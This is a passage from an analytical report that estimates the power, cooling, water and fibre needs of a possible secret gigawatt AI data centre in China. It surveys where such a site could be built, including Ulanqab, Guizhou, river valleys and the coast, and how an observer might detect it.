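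Solar power is even less steady. Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026) reports that a solar plant developer plans to build a computing centre with 1 GW of IT power at Zhongwei, in Ningxia. Solar panels in north-west China average about a sixth of their maximum output. Generating an average of even 1 GW over the year would take about 6 GW of panels, covering on the order of 100 square kilometres, and the centre would still need another source every night.

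Wind and solar farms are easy to spot, but China has so many that finding one is weak evidence of a hidden data centre. By the end of 2025, the country had 1,840 GW of wind and solar capacity, according to Global Times' *How China's desert energy bases fuel the world's largest renewable energy system*. The turbines for a gigawatt site would be about 0.15% of that. The farms are also spread across many regions. The Wire China (2025) traces the state's giant wind bases back to a 10 GW project at Jiuquan, in Gansu, and lists later ones from Xinjiang to Heilongjiang. A private power line from a wind farm to a large building would be a much better lead.

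### How big is Galaxy?

Published figures for the finished campus range from 800 MW to 3 GW. Tom's Hardware, following SemiAnalysis, gives 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027. Envision says the design can grow to "over 2GW of capacity", and Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) gives 2 GW as the planned total.

These figures may measure different things. In Lu's report, an Envision spokesperson describes the 2 GW as renewable generating capacity behind the site. At Ulanqab's capacity factor, 2 GW of wind would average 700 to 800 MW, which is about right for a campus of the size SemiAnalysis gives. But Envision also advertises room for a million AI chips. If each drew 1.6 kW, like Huawei's Ascend 910C, they would need 1.6 GW of IT power and around 2 GW in total. Gerke's figure of 3 GW is probably a mix-up, because Tom's Hardware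 gives the same figure for all of Envision's planned data centres in Inner Mongolia.

The 800 MW figure is the best guide to the near future because it has a date attached and is backed by a site visit. At the usual peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the site would draw 960 to 1,120 MW in total. If Envision finishes on time, Galaxy will be a gigawatt site by the end of 2027, although its owner may not have enough chips to fill it.

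Ulanqab could probably power several such sites. Lu puts its renewable capacity at 20.3 GW, two thirds of the total, which leaves about 10 GW of other plants, though CBS News found that fossil fuels were still the area's main source of power. China Daily's *Ulaanqab's new 1.2 million kW wind power project enters full-scale construction* (2026) describes a further 1.2 GW being built for local use at a 6 GW wind base. Demand is growing too. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects that a campus run by the data-centre company VNET will grow from 221 MW of IT power to 700 MW by the third quarter of 2027, and Global Times cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wants another gigawatt in Ulanqab. With so many large loads being built at once, one more would be hard to detect in local electricity figures.

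### Nuclear power on the coast

A large Chinese nuclear reactor produces 1.0 to 1.2 GW and runs at about 90% of its capacity over the year, with little difference between seasons. One reactor therefore comes close to supplying a gigawatt site. It has to shut down for several weeks every 12 to 18 months to refuel, and during that time the site would depend on a second reactor or the grid.

All of China's commercial reactors are on the coast, between Liaoning in the north and Hainan in the south. They are at fewer than two dozen power stations, all with published locations, so an observer could check the surroundings of every one. A site that took nuclear power through the grid could be hundreds of kilometres away, but it would compete for that power with China's most crowded provinces.

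According to the Jamestown Foundation, Beijing banned new large data centres outside its designated hubs in 2023. Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu have both nuclear reactors and hub status. Fujian, Liaoning and Hainan have reactors but no hub, so a very large new data centre next to one of their reactors would stand out.

### Private plants that bypass the grid

A private power station would keep the site's consumption out of the grid company's records. China already encourages one version of this, called "green power direct connection", which Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026) defines as wind, solar or biomass plants that supply industrial customers through dedicated lines instead of the public grid. The first Chinese data centre with such a supply was also at Ulanqab, according to the Inner Mongolia solar industry association's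 (内蒙古太阳能行业协会) *45MW/180MWh!全国首个数据中心源网荷储一体化绿电直供项目投运* (2025). The project has 200 MW of wind, 100 MW of solar and a battery that can deliver 45 MW for four hours. The battery is far too small to replace the wind farm on a calm day, so the data centre still needs the grid.

Envision runs a large off-grid plant in Inner Mongolia, which World Game Workshop's *From the Gobi Desert to Canada's North* describes as making hydrogen and ammonia with 1.4 GW of wind turbines. The plant adjusts its production to the wind in real time, according to Peking University's *Envision wedding green power, AI* (2025). An AI data centre that did the same would leave expensive chips idle for much of the year.

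American developers get steady private power from gas. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, over 2.1 GW in total, to supply 1.4 GW of IT power. The extra capacity allows for cooling and for engines under repair. The power station can also be some distance away, where an observer who looked only inside the data centre's fence would miss it. Colossus 2 in Tennessee gets electricity from turbines across the state line in Mississippi, and SemiAnalysis identified the power lines between the two.

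Gas is scarcer and more expensive in China, so a private plant there would more likely burn coal. This wouldn't be unusual, since many Chinese factories have their own coal plants, and the aluminium producer Weiqiao runs a private grid in Shandong. Going off-grid would protect a secret site from leaks at the grid company, but it would add a power station visible in satellite images.

### Factories that already use a gigawatt

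Aluminium smelters are the closest match to a gigawatt data centre. They pass a strong current through molten material day and night, and a power cut of more than a few hours can ruin the equipment as the metal hardens. A Chinese smelter uses about 13,500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so the electricity that a gigawatt site uses in a year would produce

$$\frac{8.76 \times 10^{9}\ \text{kWh}}{13{,}500\ \text{kWh per tonne}} \approx 650{,}000\ \text{tonnes of aluminium}$$

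Several Chinese smelters are bigger than that:

| Smelter | Location | Capacity (tonnes a year) | Average power at full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang Shenhuo | Zhundong, Xinjiang | about 800,000 | 1.2 GW |
| Huomei Hongjun | Holingol, Inner Mongolia | about 860,000 | 1.3 GW |
| Yunnan Shenhuo | Wenshan, Yunnan | about 900,000 | 1.4 GW |

The Xinjiang smelter has its own coal plant, Huomei Hongjun combines coal with wind, and the Yunnan smelter depends on a grid with a lot of hydropower. The smelters show that all three locations can support a constant load of more than a gigawatt, at least outside Yunnan's dry season.

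A gigawatt load is weak evidence of a data centre by itself. China caps its aluminium capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year, and running all of it would take an average of 69 GW. Even a complete list of the country's gigawatt loads would consist mostly of smelters and other heavy industry. The list would be more useful for spotting changes. For example, a smelter that stopped producing metal but kept drawing power might have been converted into a data centre that uses the same grid connection.

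### Comparing the sources

The grid in a coal region is the best supply for a secret site because it is steady and may require only a new substation and a few kilometres of line. The other sources are less reliable, easier to see, or not yet available.

| Supply | Availability of a gigawatt | Steadiness | What it leaves visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing coal plants, through the grid | Good in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang | High all year | New lines and a substation; the plants themselves change little |
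| New private coal plant | Good near mines | High with a spare unit | Chimneys, cooling structures, coal yard, railway or conveyor |
| Hydropower, through the grid | Good in Sichuan and Yunnan in summer; Guizhou also has coal | Low in winter and in droughts | New lines and a substation; the dams serve many users |
| Wind and batteries, with grid support | Good in Inner Mongolia and other northern regions | High if the grid fills the gaps | 175 or more large turbines, hundreds of battery containers, private lines |
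| Wind or solar and batteries alone | Possible in deserts and grasslands | Too low for constant use | More turbines or panels, and thousands of battery containers |
| Nuclear power | Limited to coastal provinces if the site is near the plant | High except during refuelling | A data centre or dedicated line near a known reactor |
| Private gas plant | Poor, because gas is scarce | High with spare engines | Hundreds of engines or dozens of turbines, and a pipeline |
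| Yarlung Tsangpo dams | None until the 2030s, probably | Unproven | A huge construction site and long transmission lines |

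## How the site would get rid of its heat

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, because calculations store no energy and the work of the fans ends up warming the air. A gigawatt site therefore has to release about a gigawatt of heat. This is roughly twice as much as an aluminium smelter with the same power draw, because nearly half of the smelter's electricity is stored in the metal as chemical energy.

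That gigawatt includes the electricity that the cooling equipment uses. At a peak PUE of 1.3, about 769 MW of the heat comes from IT equipment and 231 MW from cooling, power conversion and other overheads. More efficient cooling would let the same grid connection run more chips, but the total heat would stay the same.

### From the chip to the open air

In an ordinary data centre, fans blow air through the servers to carry their heat into the hall. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* describes how indoor cooling units then transfer the heat to cold water, which carries it to chillers and cooling towers. In liquid-cooled AI servers, coolant absorbs most of the heat and transfers it to the building's main water loop through a heat exchanger. Network switches and power supplies usually still warm the air, so a liquid-cooled hall also needs some air cooling.

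The temperature of the loop matters because heat only flows by itself from something warmer to something cooler. Analysys Mason (2026), a consultancy, puts the water in air-cooled facilities at about 20°C and the coolant for liquid-cooled servers at 30 to 45°C. On a 30°C afternoon, a loop at 40°C can lose heat to the air without refrigeration, but a loop at 20°C can't.

*Air-cooled chillers* provide that refrigeration. They work in almost any climate and use very little water, but their compressors typically consume 20 to 30% as much energy as the heat they remove, and more in hot weather. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 of them at the Tennessee site in August 2025, with a combined cooling capacity of roughly 200 MW. According to Epoch AI, the cooling capacity a site needs lies between its IT power and its total facility power, so a gigawatt site would need about 460 to 600 chillers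 of that size, not counting spares.

*Dry coolers* are large radiators with fans and no compressor. They use no water, and only a few per cent as much energy as they remove as heat, but they can cool the loop only to within several degrees of the outside air temperature. *Integrated design principles*, from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, says that warm-water cooling without chillers is possible in many climates and can bring PUE close to 1.10, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional designs.

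*Cooling towers* cool water by evaporation, which can bring it down only to the wet-bulb temperature. This is well below the air temperature in dry places and close to it in humid ones. Danelski, writing for the University of California, describes evaporation as the most energy-efficient cooling method in many places. Towers are also compact. Epoch calculates that seven of them, with two fans each, provide about 210 MW of cooling at a Google building in Omaha, so 26 to 33 could serve a gigawatt site.

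*Once-through cooling* takes cold water from a river, lake or sea, warms it in a heat exchanger and returns it. It needs a water intake, a pumping station and an outfall, but no outdoor fans.

| Method | Energy used, as a share of heat removed | Water for one gigawatt | Climate limit | Outdoor equipment for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | 20–30% with compressors on | Almost none | Less efficient in hot weather | 460–600 chillers |
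| Dry coolers | A few per cent | None | Air must be cooler than the loop | Several hundred fan units |
| Cooling towers | A few per cent, plus compressors if the loop must be cold | About 35,000 m³ a day evaporated | Humid air | 26–33 large towers |
| Once-through | About 1% if the water is close by | About 24 m³ a second, returned warm | Warm or scarce water | Intake, pumping station and outfall |

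A few designs don't fit any of these rows. According to Epoch, Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less viable as chips get more tightly packed.

### How much water a gigawatt needs

Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 million joules. If evaporation removed all of the site's heat, it would consume

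$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{J/s}}{2.45 \times 10^{6}\ \text{J/kg}} \approx 408\ \text{kg/s} \approx 0.41\ \text{m}^3\text{/s}$$

That comes to 35,000 cubic metres a day, or 13 million a year, about the household use of 250,000 city dwellers. Real towers evaporate less in cold weather, when much of the heat warms the air directly. But they must also drain some water to stop salt building up, which can add about a quarter to the total.

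Once-through cooling needs far more water but gives nearly all of it back. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,190 joules, so with a rise of 10°C the site would need

$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{J/s}}{4{,}190\ \text{J/(kg·°C)} \times 10\,\text{°C}} \approx 24{,}000\ \text{kg/s} \approx 24\ \text{m}^3\text{/s}$$

A single gigawatt site with cooling towers could evaporate 13 million cubic metres of water a year, about 60% of Google's total consumption in 2022. Huo Jing and Zhao Weidong of CCID, a Chinese government think tank, give Google's total as 21.2 million cubic metres in *推动黄河流域数据中心节水势在必行*, an article urging data centres in the Yellow River basin to save water.

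The site's water use looks much smaller beside national estimates, but these can include more than cooling water. DatacenterDynamics' *China data center water demand to double by 2030* reports an estimate by the non-profit China Water Risk that the country's data centres consume about 1.3 billion cubic metres a year. This can't all be cooling water at the data centres. They used 170 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Xinmin Weekly's *“热”算力的“冷”朋友* (2026), and removing all of that heat by evaporation would take only about 250 million cubic metres of water. The estimate probably includes water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

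### Ulanqab has little water to spare

A data centre at Ulanqab could not use once-through cooling because the area has no river that can reliably supply 24 cubic metres a second. It could use cooling towers, but anyone who follows the local water supply would easily notice their water use.

Daihai, the area's best-known lake, has been shrinking for decades. In 2024 it received 22.88 million cubic metres of replenishment water, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia achieves results in river and wetland eco-water replenishment* (2025). A gigawatt site could evaporate more than half that amount in a year. The coal plant beside the lake once used lake water for cooling, but engineers converted it to air cooling to protect the lake.

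The Inner Mongolia government's *第二轮中央生态环境保护督察第18项整改任务完成情况表* (2023) records that a nearby ski resort took 266,000 cubic metres of groundwater without permission between 2017 and March 2022 to make snow. A gigawatt site would evaporate that much in under eight days. The case is also a reason not to rely on regulators to expose a site. Local officials knew about the pumping by 2019, but it continued until central government inspectors took up the case. The eventual fine was 20,000 yuan (about $3,000), plus extra water tax.

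The price of water would not stop a determined state either. A 2024 water tax notice from the regional government doubles the normal rate in areas with severe shortages and quadruples it for unapproved use. The quota is a harder limit, because the Inner Mongolia government's *内蒙古自治区人民政府关于《乌兰察布市国土空间总体规划（2021—2035年）》的批复* (2024) approves Ulanqab's development as a national computing hub but holds the city's total water use to a cap set by the region. A secret site would have to take water from other users or use treated sewage, which would require most of the sewage from a city of a few hundred thousand people.

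Dry conditions don't rule out cooling towers, though. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* page for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, shows them in use. If evaporation removed all its heat at full load, that site would consume roughly 7,000 to 8,400 cubic metres of water a day. Water scarcity doesn't always deter planners either. Officials worried about how much water data centres would need in arid Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, but the authorities went on to build a new cluster there beside a reservoir, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan*.

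### Rivers, lakes and the sea

In the south-west, a gigawatt of heat could disappear into a large river. China's surface-water standard limits the average weekly warming that people may cause to 1°C. A river needs a flow of about 240 cubic metres a second to absorb a gigawatt within that limit. These three rivers have more than that on average:

| River and place | Approximate average flow | Average warming from one gigawatt |
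|---|---|---|
| Wu River at Wujiangdu, Guizhou | 500 m³/s | 0.5°C |
| Yalong River at Ertan, Sichuan | 1,650 m³/s | 0.15°C |
| Jinsha River at Baihetan, on the Sichuan–Yunnan border | 4,100 m³/s | 0.06°C |

The Wu River could have too little water for cooling in the dry season, depending on how much the dams upstream release. The Yalong and the Jinsha would have more margin. Evaporative cooling would take less than a thousandth of the average flow of any of the three, so measuring the water lost from the river would not reveal the site.

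It would be difficult to build close enough to a river to cool the site with its water. Lifting 24 cubic metres a second by 100 metres takes about 30 MW of pumping, and Sichuan's hydropower valleys are steep, with little flat land near the water. The data centres at Gui'an, outside Guiyang, are on a plateau well away from the Wu River, where cooling towers or dry coolers make more sense.

Lake cooling already works in China, though on a smaller scale. *Lake water tames data center heat* (Li and He, 2026) reports that the Dongjiang Lake data centre in Hunan, a province with hot summers, has an average annual PUE below 1.2. The data centre cools its servers with cold water from the lake, recovers some of the heat for its offices, and returns the warmed water to rivers.

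The sea can absorb a gigawatt of heat anywhere on the coast. A large nuclear reactor discharges about twice that much, so the site could use the same kinds of pumps and pipes as a coastal power station. Summer seawater off southern China reaches the high twenties Celsius, which is too warm for a 20°C cooling loop without refrigeration but cool enough for a 40°C one.

### What cold air changes

Ulanqab has the coldest climate of the likely locations. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives its average temperature as 4.3°C and its altitude as 1,500 metres, and counts both as advantages for cooling. The altitude also has a drawback, because air at that height is about a sixth thinner and each cubic metre carries away less heat.

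Guizhou also advertises its weather. Guiyang has mild summers, but its average temperature is about 15°C, compared with roughly 7–8°C in Stockholm. LSE's *The hidden production line behind AI* therefore overstates the cold when it describes the province's climate as cool and "Nordic".

The table compares both cities with Panzhihua, in a hot, dry valley near the Ertan dam, and Fuzhou, on the coast near a nuclear power station. The climate figures are rounded long-term values, except for Caixin's average for Ulanqab. The last two columns are rough estimates for a site with 769 MW of IT power and a 20°C cooling loop. Outside air can cool that loop without compressors in months that average below about 12°C.

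| Place | Average temperature | Warmest month | Average humidity | Months of free cooling | Extra electricity compared with Ulanqab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | 4.3°C | 20°C | 55% | 7–8 | – |
| Guiyang | 15°C | 24°C | 80% | 4–5 | 0.3 TWh a year |
| Panzhihua | 20°C | 26°C | 55–60% | 0–1 | 0.8 TWh a year |
| Fuzhou | 20°C | 29°C | 75% | 2 | 0.6 TWh a year |

The estimate assumes that compressors use one unit of electricity for every five units of heat, or about 154 MW when they run. Free cooling at Ulanqab for five and a half more months than at Fuzhou then saves

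$$154\ \text{MW} \times 5.5 \times 730\ \text{hours} \approx 0.6\ \text{TWh}$$

which is about 7% of what a gigawatt site uses in a year. The number of free-cooling months at Ulanqab is realistic, since Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, quotes a China Telecom engineer who puts the season at the company's Inner Mongolia site at more than 200 days.

The humidity figures matter mainly for cooling towers. In Panzhihua, the dry air would let the towers cool water further than you would expect from the city's heat. In Fuzhou, they would be least effective during the damp summers, when the site would need the most cooling.

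Good design can narrow the gap between warm and cold sites. One of Alibaba's buildings in Zhejiang, a warm coastal province, had a PUE of 1.17 in 2023, according to *国家绿色数据中心先进经验与典型案例之二*, an official collection of case studies. If the same building could have reached ASHRAE's 1.10 somewhere colder, the saving at 769 MW of IT power would be about 0.5 TWh a year. Xinmin Weekly's claim that each kilowatt-hour of computing needs up to half a kilowatt-hour of cooling describes an old or inefficient data centre, so it exaggerates how much a new one would gain from cold air.

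Warm-water cooling narrows the gap further. If the loop can run at 40°C, dry coolers can remove nearly all the heat, even on a summer afternoon in Guiyang. Fuzhou would still need some refrigeration or evaporation on its hottest days, when temperatures regularly pass 35°C.

A site in a cold climate doesn't necessarily need fewer chillers. If its cooling loop runs at 20°C, it must have enough chillers to handle its full heat load in July, even if they sit idle from October to April. At VNET's campus in Ulanqab, for example, Epoch AI could see in May 2026 that the ninth building had all its chillers in place. A developer can leave out the chillers only if the site has a warmer loop as well as cool summers.

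Even then, the heat has to cross a large surface to reach the air. With a temperature rise of 10°C, carrying away a gigawatt takes about 100,000 kilograms of air a second, or roughly 100,000 cubic metres at Ulanqab's altitude. Air usually passes through a dry cooler at around three metres a second, so the coils would need a total face area of

$$\frac{100{,}000\ \text{m}^3\text{/s}}{3\ \text{m/s}} \approx 33{,}000\ \text{m}^2$$

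That is nearly five football pitches. The fans could run slower in winter, but the coils have to be big enough for the hottest day on which the site runs at full power.

### China's rules and the Galaxy design

China's efficiency rules push developers away from conventional chillers. The national plan *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024) set a PUE limit of 1.25 for new large data centres by the end of 2025, and 1.2 for those in the national computing hubs. These are demanding targets. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives the average for existing Chinese data centres as 1.48, down from 1.54 a year earlier. (The limits apply to average PUE, so a site's peak PUE could be higher.)

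The plan also calls for stricter reviews of water use, which makes cooling towers harder to justify in dry regions. It encourages developers to use recycled water, liquid cooling and cold outside air, and to supply waste heat to towns in the north. A gigawatt of waste heat could warm more than 20 million square metres of housing in winter, but a secret site that supplied it would need large hot-water pipes to a city.

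Officials can enforce the limits through approvals and inspections. Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres, says approval and licensing in key regions depend on meeting PUE targets, although it quotes looser limits than the plan's. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) extends the city's energy inspections to computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks. At the usual 2.5 kW per standard rack, that is 2 MW. A gigawatt site is 500 times as big, so a secret one would need officials to exempt it. The national plan already calls for local governments to speed up energy reviews for AI centres of national importance.

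The Tom's Hardware article *China's AI build-out forces a rapid shift to liquid cooling* cites the PUE targets and hotter chips as reasons for the shift. New campuses in western China can use liquid cooling from the start, while older buildings on the coast must be converted.

Envision's Galaxy campus at Ulanqab cools its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers with a single water loop and has no conventional central chiller plant, according to Tom's Hardware, which again relies on SemiAnalysis. The shared loop has to be cool enough for the air-cooled servers, which is much easier where the warmest month averages 20°C. The article says the design depends on the local climate, but doesn't say what equipment releases the heat outdoors. It could be dry coolers, cooling towers or a mixture, perhaps with small chillers for hot days.

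Inner Mongolia therefore has large AI sites with at least three cooling designs: chillers at VNET's campus, cooling towers at Horinger and the shared loop at Galaxy. An observer who looked only for long rows of chillers could miss the newer kind. Dry coolers, like chillers, are boxes with fans, but they use much less power to remove the same heat. An observer who mistook one for the other would misjudge both the site's type and its electricity use.

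### Does the site need a cool climate?

A cool climate saves money, but a gigawatt site doesn't need one. At Ulanqab's electricity price of 0.3 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the 0.6 TWh saved compared with Fuzhou is worth about 200 million yuan, or $30 million, a year. That is a thousandth of the roughly $30 billion it typically costs to build such a site.

Cheap electricity is a much bigger attraction than cold air. Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* reports a saving of 5 billion yuan a year compared with other cities, a figure Caixin gives for a one-gigawatt data centre. This is probably near the top of the range, because it implies that the other cities charge around 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Xinmin Weekly says industrial power in Inner Mongolia costs half as much as in big cities, which would save about 3 billion yuan a year. Even the lower figure is about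 15 times what the cold air is worth.

Heat would also require a larger grid connection. With 769 MW of IT equipment, raising the peak PUE from 1.2 to 1.4 would add 154 MW to the site's maximum demand, which one more large transformer could supply. A state that had already secretly gathered half a million scarce chips would be very unlikely to give up a good location because it needed another transformer.

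A province's temperature is therefore a poor reason to exclude it from the search. Temperature predicts where commercial developers will build, and a secret site might also be built in Ulanqab, where power is cheap and there are similar buildings nearby. But most places where a site could operate without hundreds of outdoor fans are in the warmer south and east, beside large rivers or the sea. An observer should check the banks and shoreline there for intakes and outfalls that no known power station or factory uses.

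## Fibre routes, existing data-centre clusters and a ranking of regions

Fibre rules out even fewer places than temperature does. The chips inside a training site need extremely fast links to each other, but the site's connection to the outside world can be ordinary. Almost any Chinese town with a large coal plant or dam already has enough fibre, or could get it by laying cable along an existing road. However, most of the builders, engineers and buildings that look like the hidden site are in a handful of data-centre clusters.

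### What training needs from fibre

The heaviest traffic stays inside the building. Each of Nvidia's GB200 chips can send about 7.2 terabits (7.2 trillion bits) a second to the other chips in its rack. Chips that share a layer of the model must exchange results before any of them can start on the next layer, so a delay of even a few milliseconds at every exchange would leave them idle most of the time.

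Getting training data to the site is much easier. Large language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about four bytes each, 30 trillion tokens take up 120 terabytes, and a single 100-gigabit channel could deliver them in

$$\frac{120 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{bits/byte}}{100 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits/s}} = 9{,}600\ \text{s} \approx 2.7\ \text{hours}$$

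One optical fibre can carry dozens of these channels. A finished model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would take less than three minutes to send. An operator who didn't trust the network could drive the training text to the site on half a dozen hard drives. Video takes up far more space than text, so a developer who trained on a lot of it would want several channels.

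Serving users doesn't need much capacity either. If a million people each received 50 tokens a second at the same time, the text would total about 1.6 gigabits a second before overheads. Delay matters more for some services, but Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* puts the delay between Ulanqab and Beijing at under five milliseconds.

Fibre is therefore a poor lead for an observer. The cables usually run underground, and one serving a gigawatt site looks the same as one serving a small town.

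### One training run at several sites

A developer could also split one training run between distant sites. The simplest way is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After each step, the sites average the corrections they have calculated, so that all the copies stay identical. For a trillion-parameter model with two-byte corrections, each of two sites would have to send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, per step. If a step takes 16 seconds, the link needs a capacity of

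$$\frac{16\ \text{terabits}}{16\ \text{s}} = 1\ \text{terabit/s}$$

That is ten times the capacity of the channel in the previous example, but one pair of modern fibres can carry it many times over.

The distance between sites adds little delay. Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so a 2,000 km link adds ten milliseconds each way to a training step that lasts several seconds. Keeping the sites synchronised is a bigger problem, because a fault at one can stall all the others.

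Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres, and in September 2025 SemiAnalysis still singled out Google as the "master of multi-datacenter-training". Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected a new data centre in Atlanta to others, including one in Wisconsin, so that they could work on the same training jobs.

Other methods work over much slower links. Google DeepMind researchers published one called DiLoCo in 2023, in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites compare results. It needed 500 times less communication in their experiments, which would cut average traffic on the terabit link above to 2 gigabits a second. The company Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model on three continents, and its chips spent 83% of the time computing. That model was about a hundredth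 the size of the ones in these examples, so the evidence for slow links is much weaker than for fast private ones like Google's.

China's Future Network Test Facility is a fast network of that kind. It opened in December 2025 and connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of fibre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Chinese media claim that data centres on this network achieve 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The project's director, Liu Yunjie, says each step in training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it. Over 500,000 steps, the network would save about 116 days.

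These claims are physically plausible but don't prove much. Liu's figures compare his network with a worse one, not with a single data centre, and Introl doesn't report how many chips or sites were used. Introl is also a data-centre services company relaying press reports. Another of Liu's comparisons depends heavily on a slow baseline. His team sent 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in under 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days on the "regular internet". The first figure works out at about 100 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed for a research network, and the second at less than 10 megabits a second, slower than most home broadband.

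If multi-site training works well in China, a developer could split a gigawatt of training capacity across, for example, five 200 MW sites. Each would be about as big as Huawei's data centre at Horinger, and none would stand out by its size. The developer would still need nearly half a million Ascend chips, so splitting the run wouldn't ease the chip shortage.

The sites could also be close together. In a cluster, a developer could rent halls from several operators within a few kilometres of each other and link them by fibre, with a delay of less than a tenth of a millisecond. Together the halls would form a gigawatt training system that a search for a single gigawatt campus would miss.

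### East Data, West Computing

Most of China's data centres used to be near its biggest cities, where land and electricity are expensive. In 2021, four national agencies issued the East Data, West Computing plan, which directs new data centres to eight regional hubs. The plan designates ten clusters within the hubs, which are the specific districts where developers are meant to build. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes all ten clusters.

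| Hub | Cluster |
|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | A zone on the western edge of Shanghai; Wuhu |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger, which officially includes part of Ulanqab, about 130 km away |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

The plan gave the four western hubs (Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia) work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis. The official reason, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, is that these places are rich in renewable energy and have suitable climates. AI training has turned out to suit these hubs too, because no user is waiting for an instant reply.

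Politics also influenced the choice. Li Zhanshu, later Xi Jinping's chief of staff, proposed the Gui'an New Area in 2011, when he was a senior official in Guizhou. Data-centre development there began several years before the national plan, and Guizhou offered the data centres five-year tax exemptions. By 2023 the data centres were using 60% of Gui'an's electricity.

Developers can build outside the ten official clusters, and a search limited to those clusters would miss Datong, in Shanxi province. The data-centre company Chindata runs a huge campus there and gets most of its revenue from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* lists Datong, along with Ulanqab, as a place where ByteDance is building AI data centres.

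### Ulanqab

Ulanqab is the busiest inland site. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies have signed up for 109 computing projects in the city's high-tech zone, with a total investment of more than 700 billion yuan (about $100 billion). Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance, Apple and the video platform Kuaishou have a presence in the city.

Xinhua's figures in Global Times give a good idea of how much electricity this takes. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 TWh in 2025 and expects to use about 9 TWh in 2026. Averaged over the year, that is

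$$\frac{4.3\ \text{TWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}} \approx 490\ \text{MW} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{9\ \text{TWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}} \approx 1{,}030\ \text{MW}$$

All the city's data centres together therefore draw about as much power as one gigawatt site would. A secret site at full power would roughly double the total, so it would be harder to hide in local statistics than one would expect from the number of building sites. But the officials who publish the total could leave the site out.

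The site would be even larger relative to the city's declared computing capacity. Zhang gives that capacity as 190,000 petaflops, which would equal about 190,000 H100s if it is a 16-bit figure. A gigawatt of Huawei chips would provide nearly twice as much, roughly matching the 363,000 petaflops that the whole of Inner Mongolia declared in August 2026.

Ulanqab also has 260,000 unused server racks out of a total of 720,000. At the usual 2.5 kW per standard rack, they could support 650 MW of IT load, about 85% of what a gigawatt site needs. Many of the halls holding these racks probably can't cool AI servers without a refit, and some may just be waiting for chips or customers. Still, empty halls are common enough in Ulanqab that an outsider would learn little from seeing one fill up.

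Water is less of an obstacle than might be expected in such a dry region. The city bans data centres from cooling with groundwater, but it produces about 72 million cubic metres of recycled water a year. A gigawatt site with cooling towers would need around 13 million, or 18% of that. That is more than eight times what all the city's data companies used in 2025, so the water bureau would know about it.

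The fastest-growing site that outsiders have measured belongs to VNET. Epoch's satellite timeline shows how quickly a large campus can appear:

| Date | What Epoch AI found | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Builders begin clearing land | 0 |
| February 2025 | Five buildings under construction | 0 |
| July 2025 | First building operating | 38 MW |
| December 2025 | Four buildings operating | 221 MW |
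| September 2027 (projected) | All nine buildings in the first two sections operating | 700 MW |

At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 700 MW of IT power would mean 840 to 980 MW in total, so VNET would have a site close to a gigawatt three and a half years after clearing the land. VNET says the campus handles training work, but Epoch can only speculate that ByteDance owns and uses the chips. Envision's Galaxy campus, in the same zone, is for two internet companies that Tom's Hardware doesn't name. Both sites are easy to see, but outsiders can't confirm who uses them.

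### DeepSeek's gigawatt

DeepSeek's reported plan for Ulanqab is the closest public match to the site in question, although the plan is not secret. The first sign came in April 2026, when CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* reported that DeepSeek was advertising senior jobs there at up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month. At the end of July, Bloomberg reported a planned data centre of about one gigawatt. It could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project, and most of the details come from unnamed sources.

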